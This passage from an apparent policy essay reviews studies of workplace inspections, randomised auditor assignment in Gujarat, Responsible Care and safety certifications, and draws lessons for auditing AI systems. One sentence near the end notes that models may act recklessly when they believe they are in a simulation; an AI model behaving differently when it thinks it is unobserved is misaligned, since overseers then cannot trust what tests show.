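*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that safety inspectors had picked at random with 409 similar ones that they hadn't. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The study found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales.

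Employers might also respond to an inspection by hiding minor injuries, which would look like an improvement. Because minor injuries cost little, hiding them would reduce the number of recorded injuries by a larger percentage than their total cost. The estimates instead show a larger percentage fall in total cost, which is evidence against this explanation.

The study is not quite a randomised trial, because the researchers didn't have the list of workplaces that were in the draw but not selected and had to find matching workplaces themselves. For that reason, the US Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review of the study, rates its evidence on cause and effect as "moderate". According to the review, injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, which makes the comparison more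 convincing.

The same three researchers later studied a real lottery. From 2001 to 2010, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) randomly chose workplaces to inspect from 13,251 of the country's most dangerous. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, reports that being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years. The p-value was 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance. Inspectors never reached a fifth of the chosen workplaces and visited 24% of those not chosen within the next three years, which probably weakened the measured effect.

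*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. The foundation's summary gives a figure of 0.8, using a method that doesn't adjust for later visits to the comparison group. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so it paid between $1,400 and $4,250 for each serious injury prevented, depending on the estimate. Johnson and colleagues also calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces with machine learning instead of at random.

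Researchers disagree about whether fines make workplaces safer. The Institute for Work & Health's *Inspections with penalties linked to lower injuries* (2015) reports strong evidence that inspections ending in a citation or penalty reduce injuries, and weaker evidence that the chance of an inspection alone does. But *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries* (2013), a review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, found the effect of fines uncertain and rated the quality of the research low to very low. The effect is hard to measure because inspectors fine workplaces they find in a bad state, some of which would have improved anyway. Some workers in the Cochrane review also doubted that inspections help, because employers can fix a hazard just for the day of the visit.

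The closest AI counterpart would be a regulator that picks lenders or employers at random and tests their systems, rather than waiting for complaints as New York did with hiring software. Inspecting AI would be harder, because nobody can spot a biased loan model by walking through a bank the way a trained person can see a missing guard on a saw. Harm is also easier to measure in factories, since injured workers know about their injuries and have a reason to claim compensation.

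### Changing who pays the auditor

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, much as companies do for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a New York hiring audit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial that tested whether this arrangement was corrupting the audit results.

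The trial covered 473 plants. About half carried on as before. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent other technicians to repeat some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, the auditors' reports were very unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest reduction achieved without changing the pollution limits.

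This is probably the most useful study in any older field for anyone designing AI audits, because it traced the effect of auditors' pay on their reports and then on the harm itself. But the trial changed several things together, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or the repeat measurements mattered most. An honest report also helps only if someone acts on it. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant if a truthful reading showed heavy pollution, while New York's hiring law sets no such penalty for a bad audit result.

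The comparison with AI fails mainly on measurement. Two technicians who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, which can be checked against a legal limit, but two auditors of a loan model could choose different data and definitions of fairness and disagree in good faith. Paying auditors from a central fund would remove their reason to flatter the client, but repeating their measurements would be much less useful unless the regulator also specified the test.

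### Voluntary codes and certificates

The chemical industry tried to regulate itself in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main US trade association required its members to sign up to Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, plant safety and dealing with neighbours. At first there were no outside inspections, and members that ignored the codes faced no real penalty. The programme closely resembles the safety frameworks and voluntary commitments of frontier AI companies.

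In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies, using the public register in which US factories report their toxic emissions. Members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that a program without sanctions attracts companies that want the good name without doing the work. The study wasn't an experiment, and companies with worse pollution may have had other reasons both to join and to improve slowly. But if careful companies had simply been more likely to join, members would have looked better than non-members.

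In two 2013 papers, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used statistical methods to account for members choosing to join Responsible Care. They found that the programme raised members' toxic pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants, but reduced accidents by roughly 70%. One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. If so, voluntary AI frameworks would probably do more about failures that hurt the developer, such as stolen model weights or a public scandal, than about those that hurt people who will never find out, such as rejected job applicants.

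Management-system standards go a step further by requiring an outside auditor to approve a company's processes. Probably the best evidence comes from a 2024 study of OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work. Kala Viswanathan, Matthew Johnson and Michael Toffel linked certification records to US government injury data. Workplaces that sought certification were already safer than average, so a simple comparison would have overstated the standard's benefit. After accounting for this, the researchers estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%.

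This is the most encouraging result for ISO/IEC 42001, which has the same basic design. It is also evidence against the simple reading of the Gujarat trial, since the certified companies hired their own auditors too. But the two standards cover very different harms. Factory managers know most of the ways people get hurt, and injuries leave an employer with higher insurance premiums, lost workdays and angry staff. A bank loses little when its model wrongly rejects a pensioner's application, so it has less incentive to make a certified process for finding such errors work.

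Cyber Essentials, a British scheme, is more specific and requires five technical controls, including firewalls, prompt software updates and limits on who can use administrator accounts. For the basic certificate a company answers a questionnaire that an assessor reviews, and for the "Plus" version an outsider tests its systems. The British government says that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims.

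Insurance claims are a better measure than survey answers, but most of that 92% could still be due to selection. A company that bothers to get certified probably also backs up its files and trains its staff. The basic certificate also comes with free insurance for many small organisations, and some of them may forget they have it or have losses too small to be worth a claim. A company that buys a separate policy may do so because it expects to need one. Either would lower claims among certified companies relative to other companies without making them any safer.

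Some government contracts require Cyber Essentials, so certain suppliers got certified because a customer insisted, not because they were unusually careful. If their insurance claims also fell sharply after certification, and claims at similar companies without such contracts did not, the controls would explain much of the drop. An insurer that covers AI failures could run the same comparison for AI standards once enough companies have both the insurance and a certificate.

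### What the effective programmes had in common

| Programme | How specific was it? | Who checked? | What happened to those who failed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical checklist, pilot | 19 items | Researchers | Nothing | Large falls in harm, no control group |
| Surgical checklist, Ontario | A short list | Hospitals themselves | Poor figures became public | No clear change |
| Childbirth checklist, India | 28 practices | Coaches and observers | Nothing | Better practice, no clear change in harm |
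| US workplace inspections | Specific hazards | Government inspectors | Fines and orders | Injuries down by about 3% to 9% |
| Gujarat audits | Numerical limits | Randomly assigned auditors | Regulator could act | Far fewer false reports, less pollution |
| Responsible Care, early years | Broad codes | Nobody outside the industry | Very little | Pollution worse than at similar plants, fewer accidents |
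| OHSAS 18001 | Broad processes | Auditors the company hired | Could lose the certificate | Injuries down by about 20% |

Outside checks that carry some consequence have the best record here. The US inspections and the Gujarat audits, the two programmes whose checkers were backed by government power, both reduced harm, and the studies of them are among the best designed. In Ontario, hospitals' figures were public but nobody verified them, so hospitals had a reason to report 100% and little reason to do more.

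Making a checklist's tasks specific helps but isn't enough. All three checklists contained exact instructions for staff, but only the pilot's results were impressive. The task also has to be one that people often skip, that prevents a common harm, and that they have the means to carry out. Giving antibiotics on time met these conditions at the pilot hospital where so few patients had been getting them on time.

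The evidence on penalties and independent auditors is weaker than the table suggests. Fines came as part of an inspection, and nobody has randomly assigned them. OHSAS 18001 seems to have worked without independent auditors, perhaps because employers had their own reasons to want fewer injuries. The seven programmes differ in too many ways to show which feature was responsible for the results. They do suggest that independence matters most where the company gains from a false report, as it usually does when an AI system harms people outside the company.

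The better-controlled studies found that injuries fell by between 3% and about 20%. The much larger figures, such as a halving of deaths or 92% fewer insurance claims, come from comparisons that don't rule out selection or changes over time. An AI framework that cut incidents by half would therefore do better than most of what has worked in other fields.

### Where AI differs

Surgeons in Ontario did much the same operations before and after the checklist, but an AI company may replace its model several times in a year. If failures fall after it adopts a framework, the cause could be the framework or the new model. A comparison group helps only if its models change at a similar pace. AI checklists also go out of date faster. Teams could use the 2008 surgical list for years with few changes, but a list written for chatbots in 2023 would have included little about agents that can spend money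 and break into computers.

AI failures are also less well understood. Haynes and colleagues could include antibiotics on their checklist because earlier trials had found that giving them properly cuts wound infections by 33% to 88%. Few items on an AI checklist have comparable evidence. For example, no established method reliably stops a model from acting recklessly when it believes it is in a simulation. The older evidence therefore applies best to the ordinary parts of AI safety, such as access controls, testing each group of users and knowing how to switch a system off, and less to failures that come from how a model learned to behave.

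The biggest practical difference from AI is that these fields already kept records. Ontario had a record of each operation and death, US employers' insurers recorded injuries, and chemical companies had to report emissions whether or not they had joined Responsible Care. Researchers could therefore study these programmes years later without asking anyone's permission to count outcomes. Denominators mattered even in Ontario, where the number of operations barely changed. Deaths in the study fell by about 8%, and roughly a third of that fall came from hospitals doing fewer operations in the second period. The distortion would be far larger for an AI product whose use triples in a year.

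AI has an advantage over all of these fields because researchers can repeat a test on identical cases. A tester can send a model the same loan applications before and after a bank adopts a framework, whereas a surgeon can't perform the same operation on the same patient both with and without the checklist. If regulators required that kind of access, researchers could measure some AI failures more precisely than anyone has measured surgical ones.
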